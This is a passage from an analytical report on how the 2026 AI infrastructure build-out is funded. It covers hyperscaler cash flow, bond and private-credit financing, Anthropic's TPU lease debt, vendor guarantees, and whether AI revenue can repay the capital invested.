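If all three happened together, the yearly cost would rise by about 16%. If companies cut their spending by 1% for every 1% increase in cost, capex would be about 14% lower than otherwise, and at its recent 70% growth rate it would make up the difference in a little over three months. If companies responded three times as strongly, capex would be about 35% lower and would take ten months to catch up.

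A one-time increase in cost lowers the level of spending but slows its growth only while companies adjust their plans. Growth then returns to the pace set by demand and technology, though spending stays below its earlier trend. Growth would slow permanently only if the user cost kept rising year after year, or if higher costs made investors lose confidence in AI altogether.

Repealing full expensing could disrupt companies more through its effect on cash than through its effect on cost. Suppose a company has been spending $100 billion a year on eligible equipment and has no deductions left from earlier years. In the first year after repeal, it could deduct only $20 billion, and its tax bill would rise by $16.8 billion. In the second year, its bill would be $10.1 billion higher than under full expensing, and the extra tax would total about $38 billion over five years.

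Hyperscalers have little spare cash to absorb the loss of full expensing. Goldman Sachs expected them to have about $778 billion of operating cash flow and $750 billion of capex in 2026, Murugaboopathy reported, which leaves $28 billion. If $400 billion of that capex is eligible US equipment, full expensing reduces their 2026 tax by about $67 billion compared with the five-year schedule. About $16 billion of that is offset because they already took deductions on 2025 purchases that they would otherwise take in 2026, so the net gain is about $51 billion. Without that gain, their capex would exceed their cash flow, and they would have to borrow the difference or build less.

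## Who is paying for the build-out, and could they stop?

Until 2026, the hyperscalers paid for most of the AI build-out with cash from their existing businesses, mainly advertising, online retail, software and cloud services. Their capital spending has now caught up with that cash, so continued growth of 70% a year depends on lenders and shareholders, who could stop supplying new money within months. If they did, spending could not keep growing at that rate, but it would probably stay near its present level for a while, because the hyperscalers' own cash could cover it and companies have signed contracts years ahead.

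### When spending overtook cash flow

Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus cash capex. A company with negative free cash flow has to use up savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building. Epoch AI used the five hyperscalers' quarterly filings to estimate when their combined free cash flow would turn negative. It fitted constant growth rates to their operating cash flow and cash capex from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, so on these trends capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

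The crossing date depends a little on the method. Starting the cash-flow fit as early as the first quarter of 2022 moves it by up to about a quarter in either direction. Adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter, since Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year. Epoch AI also left out finance leases because they require little cash at signing.

These changes matter little because capex is growing so much faster than operating cash flow. Capex grows 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%, so capex as a share of operating cash flow rises by a factor of about 1.38 each year. Even if operating cash flow were 10% higher than Epoch AI estimated, capex would overtake it less than four months later. If both trends continued, the companies would need outside money or savings for 28% of their capex a year after that point, and for 48% after two years.

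As a first check, the table compares Epoch AI's projected dates with third-quarter free cash flow reported by the Chinese news site 央广网 in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026).

| Company | Projected crossing | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | first quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

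Together, the four companies spent $26 billion more than their operations brought in. A year earlier they had about $62 billion left over, judging by the running totals Fitzgerald published. Epoch AI found that Oracle was already spending more than its operations brought in, so adding it would probably make the total more negative. The group as a whole therefore reached that point on schedule.

Free cash flow turned negative two quarters early at Alphabet and four quarters early at Meta, but one quarter's results can be misleading. That quarter, Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up stocks of the TPU systems it sells to customers. Without the fine, its free cash flow would still have been about −$3.9 billion. Meta's shortfall was only 6% of its capex. Over the twelve months to September, the four companies still had $62 billion of free cash flow, down from $209 billion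 a year earlier.

Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion over those twelve months, 29% more than a year earlier, and free cash flow of −$42.4 billion. Its capex was therefore about 125% of its operating cash flow.

Hyperscalers can be short of cash and still very profitable, because they pay for a chip at once but deduct its cost from their profits over several years. Amazon's operating margin in the third quarter was its highest ever.

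### What the hyperscalers could build alone

If operating cash flow grows another 23% from the $778 billion Goldman Sachs expected for 2026, it will reach about $957 billion in 2027. The companies could then raise capex 28% from its 2026 level of $750 billion without outside money, and 23% a year afterwards if cash flow kept growing at the same rate. If chips also kept improving at 1.49× a year, the computing power the companies bought would still almost double every year.

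If capex followed the 70% trend, it would reach $1,275 billion in 2027, about $320 billion more than the cash available. Losing all outside funding would therefore slow growth sharply, but it would not force total spending below its 2026 level.

That calculation rests on optimistic assumptions about the hyperscalers. It assumes that they pay nothing to shareholders and that their cash flow keeps growing during a slump, although some of it comes from AI developers who rent their computers. The cash is also not distributed among the companies in line with their spending. Amazon's operating cash flow would be about $207 billion after another year of 23% growth, less than the $220 billion it plans to spend in 2026. Amazon and Oracle would have to cut back, although Microsoft could expand.

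### Bonds and new shares

Bonds are the largest source of outside money for the hyperscalers. The Bank of England, which counts SpaceX as a sixth hyperscaler, expects them to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies. The rating agency S&P Global expects the leading cloud companies to issue more than $400 billion.

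In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) counted about $99 billion of debt issued by Amazon so far this year, $80 billion by Alphabet, $25 billion each by Meta and Oracle, and none by Microsoft. Brill manages bonds at the investment company Invesco, whose funds may hold this debt, and considers the borrowing more manageable than these totals suggest. Hyperscaler debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have risen by $323 billion.

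A company that borrows $1.13 for each extra dollar of yearly earnings is normally safe. But this measure of earnings leaves out depreciation, which is a large cost for a business whose chips last about five years. The company will have to spend some of the extra earnings on replacement chips instead of repaying debt.

Lenders also expect the boom to slow. Brill forecasts that the hyperscalers' free cash flow will bottom out at about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029, as capex growth moderates. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports a similar forecast from S&P, which expects negative free cash flow at all six companies in 2026 and 2027 and no recovery until 2029. S&P's models generally assume that capex growth will slow in 2028 as revenue accelerates.

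Brill's numbers imply that capex growth would have to slow from 61% in 2027 to an average of at most 19% a year in 2028 and 2029 for free cash flow to return to zero in 2029. This assumes that operating cash flow starts at $778 billion in 2026 and grows 30% a year, the rate Brill cites for earnings, reaching about $1,010 billion in 2027 and $1,710 billion in 2029. Free cash flow of −$200 billion in 2027 would then mean capex of about $1,210 billion that year.

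Bond buyers' current willingness to lend doesn't support a forecast that 70% growth will continue to 2030, because they are lending on the expectation that growth will fall to less than a third of that rate after 2027.

Hyperscalers have started to sell shares as well. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). The total is more than four times its third-quarter free cash flow shortfall, so Alphabet was either building a reserve or raising money for other purposes too. Meta is creating a new class of shares that it could sell without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, according to Axios (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Meta also has more than $82 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover a shortfall like the third quarter's for years.

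After the October results, Meta's shares fell 7% in a day and Alphabet's fell 12.6%, Alphabet's worst day since it went public. Weak advertising revenue, as well as spending, contributed to Alphabet's fall. Alphabet would then have to sell about 14% more shares to raise the same amount. The extra cost is modest, but repeated falls could make managers reluctant to sell shares at all.

### Private credit and special-purpose companies

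Some borrowing for the build-out does not appear in the hyperscalers' capex or on their balance sheets. Part of it comes from private credit funds, which lend money from insurers, pension funds and other large investors directly to companies. The borrower is often a special-purpose company created to own one data center or one batch of chips, and the lenders' claim is on that company's assets and rent. The hyperscaler that uses the building does not have to borrow the full price itself.

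Meta uses this structure for data centers in Louisiana and Texas. Fitzgerald reports that the projects should cost $41 billion and that Meta will own 20% of them and start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Other investors therefore have to supply about $33 billion. Because that money stays out of Meta's capex, Epoch AI's crossover understates how much the build-out already relied on outside funds. Amazon has announced an arrangement to borrow up to $80 billion against the hardware it buys, according to 冀's article for 央广网.

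In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank of England expected outside investors to finance about half of AI infrastructure spending over the following five years, mostly through debt. Industry estimates of that spending exceeded $5 trillion.

### How Anthropic financed its chips and data centers

AI developers depend on outside money even more than the hyperscalers do, because the clusters they want can cost more than their yearly revenue. In the best-documented case, Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the build-out. Investors committed much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged.

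AI XPV Platform, a special-purpose company, borrows about $34.5 billion to buy more than one gigawatt of TPU systems, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, and the systems serve as collateral. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, alongside Blackstone and several global banks. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, agreed to cover part of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying.

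The debt has three parts, known as tranches.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above Treasury yields | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | last | no |

Suppose Anthropic defaulted while it still owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for $17 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would receive the $17 billion and $13 billion from Broadcom, which has capped its total exposure at $29 billion. The B lenders would get nothing. Broadcom could take over Anthropic's lease instead of selling the racks.

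The 2.75-point difference between the A2 and B interest rates is an upper limit on what the backstop is worth to A2 lenders, because they are also repaid before B lenders. For five-year hardware, paying 8.5% instead of 5.75% raises the yearly cost by about 8%. If lenders had been willing to lend the whole sum at 8.5%, Anthropic could probably have afforded it.

The more important unknown is how much investors would have lent if Broadcom had promised nothing. They provided $4.5 billion without its promise and $30 billion with it. Since no one offered the full amount without a backstop, the deal does not show whether Broadcom only lowered the cost of borrowing or made most of the money available.

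Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. They will lease the capacity to Fluidstack, a cloud company that will supply it to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At Lake Mariner, a site TeraWulf is building, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a payment toward the debt. In return, Google received the right to buy TeraWulf shares.

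Even with this support, the $3.2 billion Lake Mariner loan has a 7.75% interest rate. Hutcheson suggests that lenders are charging for the risk of construction delays and for the limits on Google's promise, which takes effect only when each lease begins.

### Would lenders do it again, on a larger scale?

Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic raised almost all this money against future payments when it was much smaller. Its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, so it can promise larger payments today. If the first loans perform well, more investors should become comfortable with this kind of debt.

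Events since then support that conclusion for the near term. SpaceX agreed to a $32 billion chip loan in November (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*), despite the past year's rise in long-term interest rates. Another percentage point on the A2 rate would add only about 3% to the yearly cost of Anthropic's chips, so higher rates alone would not have stopped its deal.

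The conclusion is harder to extend to 2028 or 2030 because the amounts are much larger. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the TPU deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At that deal's price per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would require up to $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom backed the same share, it could be liable for up to about $580 billion, an amount that would shrink as customers paid their rent. Either lenders will have to accept much less support, or other guarantors will have to join.

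Broadcom's guarantee is also weakest in a general AI slump, when Anthropic would be most likely to default. Broadcom would then be losing chip orders, the racks would be hard to sell, and other customers might be calling on its guarantees. Bankers call this wrong-way risk. Google is a safer guarantor because of its large advertising profits, but it is already spending more than its operations bring in.

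Anthropic's success is also a favorable case, because it was among the fastest-growing companies in the industry and raised the money when investors were eager. Lenders trust CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, less. Its unsecured notes due in 2031 recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, a yield of about 18%, Faisal reports. That yield makes it very expensive for CoreWeave to expand with new unsecured debt. A funding reversal could therefore stop the weakest borrowers long before it reached the leading developers.

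### Suppliers that fund their own customers

Vendor-supported financing is spreading beyond Broadcom and Google. According to 冀's 央广网 article, Nvidia is backing OpenAI's lease on an eight-gigawatt site in Ohio, a commitment on the order of $100 billion. Nvidia has also given several data center projects residual value guarantees, promises to make up the difference if the assets lose more value than expected.

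Suppliers also buy shares in their customers. Amazon invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI and is its largest cloud provider. Critics call such arrangements circular, because the supplier's money can return to it as revenue.

Circular deals still produce real computers, but they make demand look more independent than it is. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, and investors take this as a sign of strong demand and bid up its shares, which makes the next investment easier. If investors lose confidence, the chipmaker invests less, so its sales fall.

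These stakes already have a large effect on reported profits. For the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion, which included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its investment in Anthropic. Alphabet's profit fell about 25% in the third quarter, mainly because of losses on its investments in other companies. These gains and losses are not cash, so they do not immediately change what a company can spend. But they make the suppliers look strongest when valuations are high, which is also when the suppliers give the most guarantees.

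Developers can reduce this dependence by selling shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), its base offering raised about $81 billion, considerably more than all the debt that Hutcheson traced. Anthropic doesn't have to repay this money, so its leases are safer. But the listing was possible because investors were optimistic, and a developer that waits until it is short of money may not get the same terms.

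### What the critics of AI financing have found

The Bank of England is the most prominent official critic of the financing. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and argues that this makes stress in one area more likely to spread to others. The Bank estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as existing debt. The total is what the companies might have to pay, and much of it would cost them nothing unless someone else defaulted.

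Tobias Adrian, special adviser to the head of the International Monetary Fund, has made a similar argument about contagion. He said AI companies have invested so heavily in one another that a fall in one company's profits could quickly affect the rest. He also pointed to borrowing by the companies and their shareholders, which could force both to sell in a downturn.

Rating agencies are more worried about obligations they cannot measure. EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026) reports that Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, said some of the hyperscalers' guarantees may be missing from their disclosures, though he had no estimate of the amount. On October 30, S&P changed its outlook for Meta's credit rating from stable to negative, citing uncertainty over capex and free cash flow. S&P also considers Amazon's and Meta's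 debt close to the level at which it would downgrade them.

None of these critics has found a general withdrawal of funds. The Bank reported that spillovers between markets had been limited. Habib saw no need to change ratings after a selloff in AI bonds. Brill put the average spread on US investment-grade bonds at just under 80 basis points at the end of November, which is low by historical standards.

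Lenders have become more selective. Brill reports that they want faster repayment, completed buildings instead of construction sites, and stronger protection in leases. Faisal reports that Citi and JPMorgan have offered AI loans to other investors to reduce their own exposure, and that some private credit funds are choosing deals more carefully. The preference for completed buildings could slow growth even if total credit stays the same, because someone has to finance construction first.

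The evidence therefore supports both Hutcheson and the critics, over different periods. Strong companies can still raise money for the projects they are planning now. The projects needed to continue the trend after 2027 depend on investors who have not yet committed, and who would lose money on many related companies at once if AI revenue fell short of their expectations.

### What would continue if investors changed their minds

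Some spending would continue even if investors lost interest, because companies have signed contracts or lenders have already supplied the money. The table separates these commitments from plans that a company could drop without breaking a contract.

| Commitment or plan | Amount | Would it outlast a change of mood? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's purchase commitments | $924 billion | mostly, though suppliers may agree to delays |
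| Alphabet's leases not yet begun and other obligations | $152 billion | yes, if the landlord finishes the building |
| Debt for Anthropic's five data centers | $15.2 billion | yes, investors have already supplied the money |
| Debt for Anthropic's TPU systems | $34.5 billion | yes, lenders have committed it and release it as racks arrive |
| Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone's platform after its first deal | up to $655 billion | no, each new deal needs willing lenders |
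| Hyperscalers' plans to spend more in 2027 | no contract total | only the part under contract |

The lenders financing Anthropic's TPUs expect to release the money in about 16 stages, with about $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. Lenders that have made such a commitment cannot simply withdraw, but they can refuse to join the next deal. If lenders refused, the chips already under contract would still arrive, but companies would later order less capacity than they had hoped.

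Hyperscalers' contracts with their own customers are less reliable protection. Microsoft has $677 billion in signed contracts that it has yet to fulfill, 73% more than a year earlier, 央广网 reports. Amazon's cloud division has $578 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026). If all of Anthropic's commitment to Amazon were still outstanding, it would make up about a sixth of that $578 billion. AI developers depend partly on investors, so a funding reversal could leave hyperscalers with firm obligations to their suppliers while their customers could not pay them.

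Hyperscalers can also cut some kinds of spending faster than others. Chips and other short-lived equipment made up about 75% of Microsoft's capex in the third quarter, up from 50% a year before, 凤凰网 reports. About 65% of Alphabet's infrastructure spending went to servers and networking equipment. A company can stop ordering servers once its existing contracts run out, but a half-finished building is worth little until someone completes it. The shift toward chips therefore makes spending easier to cut, except where companies have ordered chips years ahead.

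### How long the committed spending lasts

Alphabet gives the clearest figures. Its purchase commitments and other obligations total $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That amount would cover more than five years of capex at the 2026 rate of about $200 billion a year, or a little over two years if capex kept growing 70% a year.

Alphabet's contracts spread the spending over several years. If it is even from October 2026 to the end of 2031, it comes to about $205 billion a year, almost the same as Alphabet's 2026 capex. Some of that will pay for electricity and for TPU systems that Alphabet sells to others. The contracts could hold capex near its present level for several years, but they do not commit Alphabet to increasing it much.

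The Bank's $4 trillion is a starting point for a rough estimate for the hyperscalers as a group. Part of it is debt that paid for past spending, and part is guarantees that may never cost anything. The next table shows three cases, in which a third, a half or two-thirds of the total is future purchases and leases for data centers and equipment. It compares each amount with $750 billion of capex in 2026, counting from October.

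| Share of the $4 trillion | Committed spending | Lasts at the 2026 rate | Lasts at 70% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | $1.3 trillion | 1.8 years | 1.1 years |
| One half | $2.0 trillion | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| Two thirds | $2.7 trillion | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |

In the middle case, funding would last until about mid-2029 if spending stayed at the 2026 rate, but only until spring 2028 if spending kept growing on trend. These durations are probably too long for the weakest companies and too short for Alphabet, which accounts for about a quarter of the total. They also assume companies could use all their commitments early, so they are closer to upper limits than to forecasts.

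A funding reversal in early 2027 would therefore have little effect on the number of chips delivered that year. It would show up first in new contracts, so Alphabet's purchase commitments, which it reports every quarter, should stop growing before its capex does. If commitments fell while spending continued, the company would be working through old orders without replacing them.

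## Can AI revenue replace investors' money?

Revenue is the strongest argument that the compute trend could outlast current financial conditions, because customers keep paying for a useful product even when lenders lose confidence in the company that makes it. If those payments covered the cost of the build-out, AI spending could survive a funding reversal. The generative AI industry earns about $200 billion a year but would need roughly $430 billion to $860 billion to repay the capital that companies have invested. Until this autumn, however, revenue was growing much faster than spending, and a few more years of that would close the gap.

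### How fast revenue has grown

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which together seem to hold most of the frontier AI market.

| Date | Combined annualized revenue | Yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1× |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7× |
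| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5× |

Annualized revenue, or run rate, is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. It is an informal measure that companies calculate differently. OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

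The two companies also record sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer buys $100 of model use from a cloud provider that keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and OpenAI records $80. The combined total is therefore somewhat higher than it would be under OpenAI's method. Press reports put Anthropic's run rate at $65 billion at the end of July, which agrees with its accounts, since its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to $68 billion a year.

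Growth may have slowed during 2026. The two companies' combined run rate was about $55 billion at the end of March, so it nearly doubled in three months and then took four months to double again. These figures imply that growth fell from about 11× a year to 7×, though You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts are too uncertain to take such calculations literally.

### The slowdown in late 2026

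OpenAI's growth has since stalled. It ended November with a revenue run rate of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). In October, it expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), published by the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

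The timing of OpenAI's slowdown points to its products. Revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, when the company released GPT-6, and customers then gave GPT-6.2 a cool reception in November. *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth* (TickerTrends, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's run rate rose 13.4% in the four weeks to September 24, but only 1.9% in the nearly eight weeks to November 25. These data vendor estimates are higher than the press reports but show the same pattern. Most of those eight weeks came before GPT-6.2, so a weak model cannot fully explain the slowdown.

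Anthropic's growth also slowed, but from a much higher rate. Its revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to the company's amended listing documents (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Growth of 47% a quarter is still about 4.6× a year, close to the combined pace of the two companies in 2025. Price cuts and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, it would have grown about 52%.

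Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million in the same quarter. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost more than multi-year ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

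Bad news about revenue also affects funding quickly. OpenAI has cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by November 6, Huxiu reports. CoreWeave's shares fell 12% the day after reports of the stall. Revenue could protect AI investment when investors lose confidence for other reasons, such as a rise in interest rates, but disappointing revenue can itself make them lose confidence.

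### The payback condition

An investment pays for itself if yearly revenue covers the user cost of the equipment and the cost of running it. Leaving out tax, that means

revenue ≥ capex / useful life + operating cost + cost of capital × capital invested.

Suppose companies have invested $1 trillion, about what the world now spends on AI infrastructure in a year. Operating costs are $100 billion a year and investors require 8%. If the equipment lasts five years, the industry needs

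$200 billion + $100 billion + $80 billion = $380 billion a year.

If it lasts only three years, the first term rises to $333 billion and the total to about $513 billion.

The last term is a little too high because it applies 8% to the full trillion even after revenue has repaid part of it. Accounting for repayment, as in the earlier user cost figures, lowers the totals to about $350 billion and $488 billion.

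Running a trillion dollars' worth of data centers would take about $24 billion of the $100 billion, at the $0.9 billion a year that Epoch AI gives for a $38 billion site. The rest has to cover the staff, sales and other costs of the companies that turn computing into products. Anthropic had $17.5 billion of operating expenses in the third quarter. Subtracting the nearly $10 billion that Epoch AI estimates for compute, and the donation charge, leaves about $5.5 billion, or a third of revenue. At the same ratio, an industry with $380 billion of revenue would spend more than $120 billion on such costs, so $100 billion is not a generous allowance.

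The research group Exponential View estimated the generative AI industry's revenue at about $175 billion a year in June 2026, counting money that passes between AI companies only once. You and Bye report that it was approaching $200 billion by late August. That is about half of the $380 billion and two-fifths of the $513 billion.

### How long a chip earns money

The useful life matters more than any other number in the formula, and Wang and Chen list it among the assumptions that payback estimates depend on. It is partly an accounting choice. A company that spreads the cost of a chip over five years records a fifth of the price as depreciation each year. If the chip becomes worthless after three years, the company has overstated its profits until then and has to write off the remaining 40% at once.

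Newer chips usually undercut older ones before the older ones wear out. Since 2023, the computing power a dollar buys in new chips has grown 1.49× a year. If that continues, a buyer can match a three-year-old chip for 30% of its original price, and a five-year-old chip for 14%. If rents fall at the same rate, an owner who wants to earn 8% a year over five years has to collect 45% of the purchase price in the first year and only 9% in the fifth. On $1 trillion of chips, the owner would have to collect about $450 billion in the first year, not counting operating costs.

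Under those assumptions, a chip earns about 42% of its lifetime revenue in the first year, measured in today's money. A data center that opens a year before its customers arrive therefore loses far more than the 20% of its value that five-year depreciation implies. The old chips would still be worth running in year five, since they would earn 9% of their price that year, well above the 2% or 3% it costs to operate them.

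Rents rose in early 2026 instead of falling, and Anthropic paid extra for compute at short notice, so the shortage has probably left owners of older chips better off than the calculation implies. If supply caught up with demand, rents could drop quickly toward the cost of computing on new chips, and investors who had assumed their chips would have a long life would lose money even though the chips still worked.

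### What the comparison leaves out

Dividing the industry's AI revenue by all the capital invested understates the hyperscalers' returns, because much of what they gain from their spending never appears as AI revenue. Epoch AI notes that Google and Meta split their computing power among their AI labs, outside cloud customers and other uses. When Meta uses chips to choose which ads to display, the gain appears as advertising revenue. If AI raised the sales of a $200 billion advertising business by 10%, estimates of generative AI revenue would miss the extra $20 billion a year. Companies also use AI to write their own software, which lowers costs without producing sales.

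Some capex, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses and ordinary cloud servers, has nothing to do with AI. Total capex is a particularly poor comparison for the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, since the two companies used only 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

These omissions make the gap look larger than it is, but it is hard to tell by how much. Companies do not report how much of their advertising revenue is due to AI, and older, cheaper systems would have brought in some of that revenue anyway.

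### When could revenue catch up?

The revenue companies need grows with their AI capex. If capex has reached $1 trillion a year after growing 70% a year, and equipment lasts five years, companies have about $2.3 trillion of it in service or under construction. At $380 billion of annual revenue per trillion dollars of equipment, they need about $860 billion a year, and that amount also grows 70% a year.

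The table shows how long revenue, starting from $200 billion, would take to meet the payback condition. The last column assumes that advertising, internal use and other business repay half the capital, which lowers the present requirement to about $430 billion.

| Yearly growth of AI revenue | AI sales must repay all the capital | AI sales must repay half |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
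| 2.5× | 3.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 2× | 9.0 years | 4.7 years |
| 1.7× or less | never | never |

A nine-year wait effectively means never, because capex would by then exceed $100 trillion a year. Doubling revenue every year would be extraordinary for any industry of this size, but it would still not justify 70% growth in capex unless other business repaid much of the capital. If revenue growth fell to that rate, capex growth would probably have to slow, even with patient investors.

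The industry would also need more revenue to do without investors than to repay them. To pay for all new equipment from sales, it would need revenue equal to this year's capex plus operating costs, or about $1.23 trillion, compared with $860 billion to repay investors. At 3× annual growth, revenue would reach $1.23 trillion after 3.2 years.

### Does the revenue itself depend on investors?

Revenue is independent evidence of demand only if it would continue without investors' support. Companies might be selling below cost and covering the loss with investors' money. Their customers might be start-ups paying with venture capital, or buyers paying with money that the seller itself invested in them.

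Anthropic does not seem to be selling below cost. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and had $16.3 billion of revenue. It spent far more, $9.7 billion, on compute for research and development. Anthropic's own measure of revenue per dollar of compute rose from about 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. It fell to about 1.7 in the third quarter, when compute spending was near $10 billion.

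Customers have paid for most of Anthropic's recent growth. Its free cash flow was about $3.45 billion in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. These figures make Anthropic look somewhat more financially independent than it is, because cloud companies and lenders bought most of the hardware it uses.

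OpenAI depends much more on investors' money. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts for 2025, verified by the Financial Times, in which OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, or $2.60 spent for each dollar earned. Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. Huxiu's comparison with Anthropic suggests that revenue that quarter was about $10 billion, so OpenAI still spent about $2.35 for each dollar it earned.

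If investors stopped funding its losses, OpenAI could keep most of its subscribers for a while, but it would have to cut training, and customers move quickly to better models. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 has attracted 5.9% of developers' spending on model access, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after its release. OpenAI has enough cash to delay those cuts. A person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last nearly three years at the $45 billion it expects to burn in 2026.

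Customers who depend on venture capital are harder to count. Reuters found that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic did not name them, but *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that some investors guessed its two largest customers were the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Venture capitalists have funded Cursor's maker heavily, while GitHub belongs to Microsoft.

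Anthropic's customer base has broadened since then. In the year to September 2026, the number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to more than 11,900, and about 250 of them spent more than $10 million. If start-ups still supplied a fifth of its revenue and halved their purchases after a funding reversal, revenue would fall 10%. Anthropic would make that up in about a month at its third-quarter growth rate, but would need most of a year at OpenAI's current, slower rate.

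Suppliers' investments in their customers distort cloud revenue more than model revenue. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025, around $16 billion, went to Microsoft. That was more than OpenAI earned from all its customers, so part of Microsoft's recorded sales must have come from OpenAI's investors, which include Microsoft itself. Customers' payments for ChatGPT or Claude are better evidence of demand, because few of those customers have invested in the companies they buy from.

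### Customers who can leave

Even revenue that doesn't depend on investors' money is less secure than the costs it has to cover. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on how much they use, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than two months' worth at the third-quarter rate.

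Anthropic's own commitments are much firmer. They total $895.4 billion, including $70 billion due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, that $70 billion would use up all of it. Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of the main infrastructure contracts by value. Its liquidity of $146.6 billion at the end of September would cover two years of payments at $70 billion a year without any revenue, so it could survive a short pause.

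Axios reported in April that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute. At the time, he was willing to lose some customers to avoid doing so. Anthropic has since signed very large long-term contracts, partly to replace the expensive short-term compute that caused its third-quarter loss. Growth has made the company less dependent on investor sentiment and more dependent on its own sales forecasts.

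### A surge or continuing automation?

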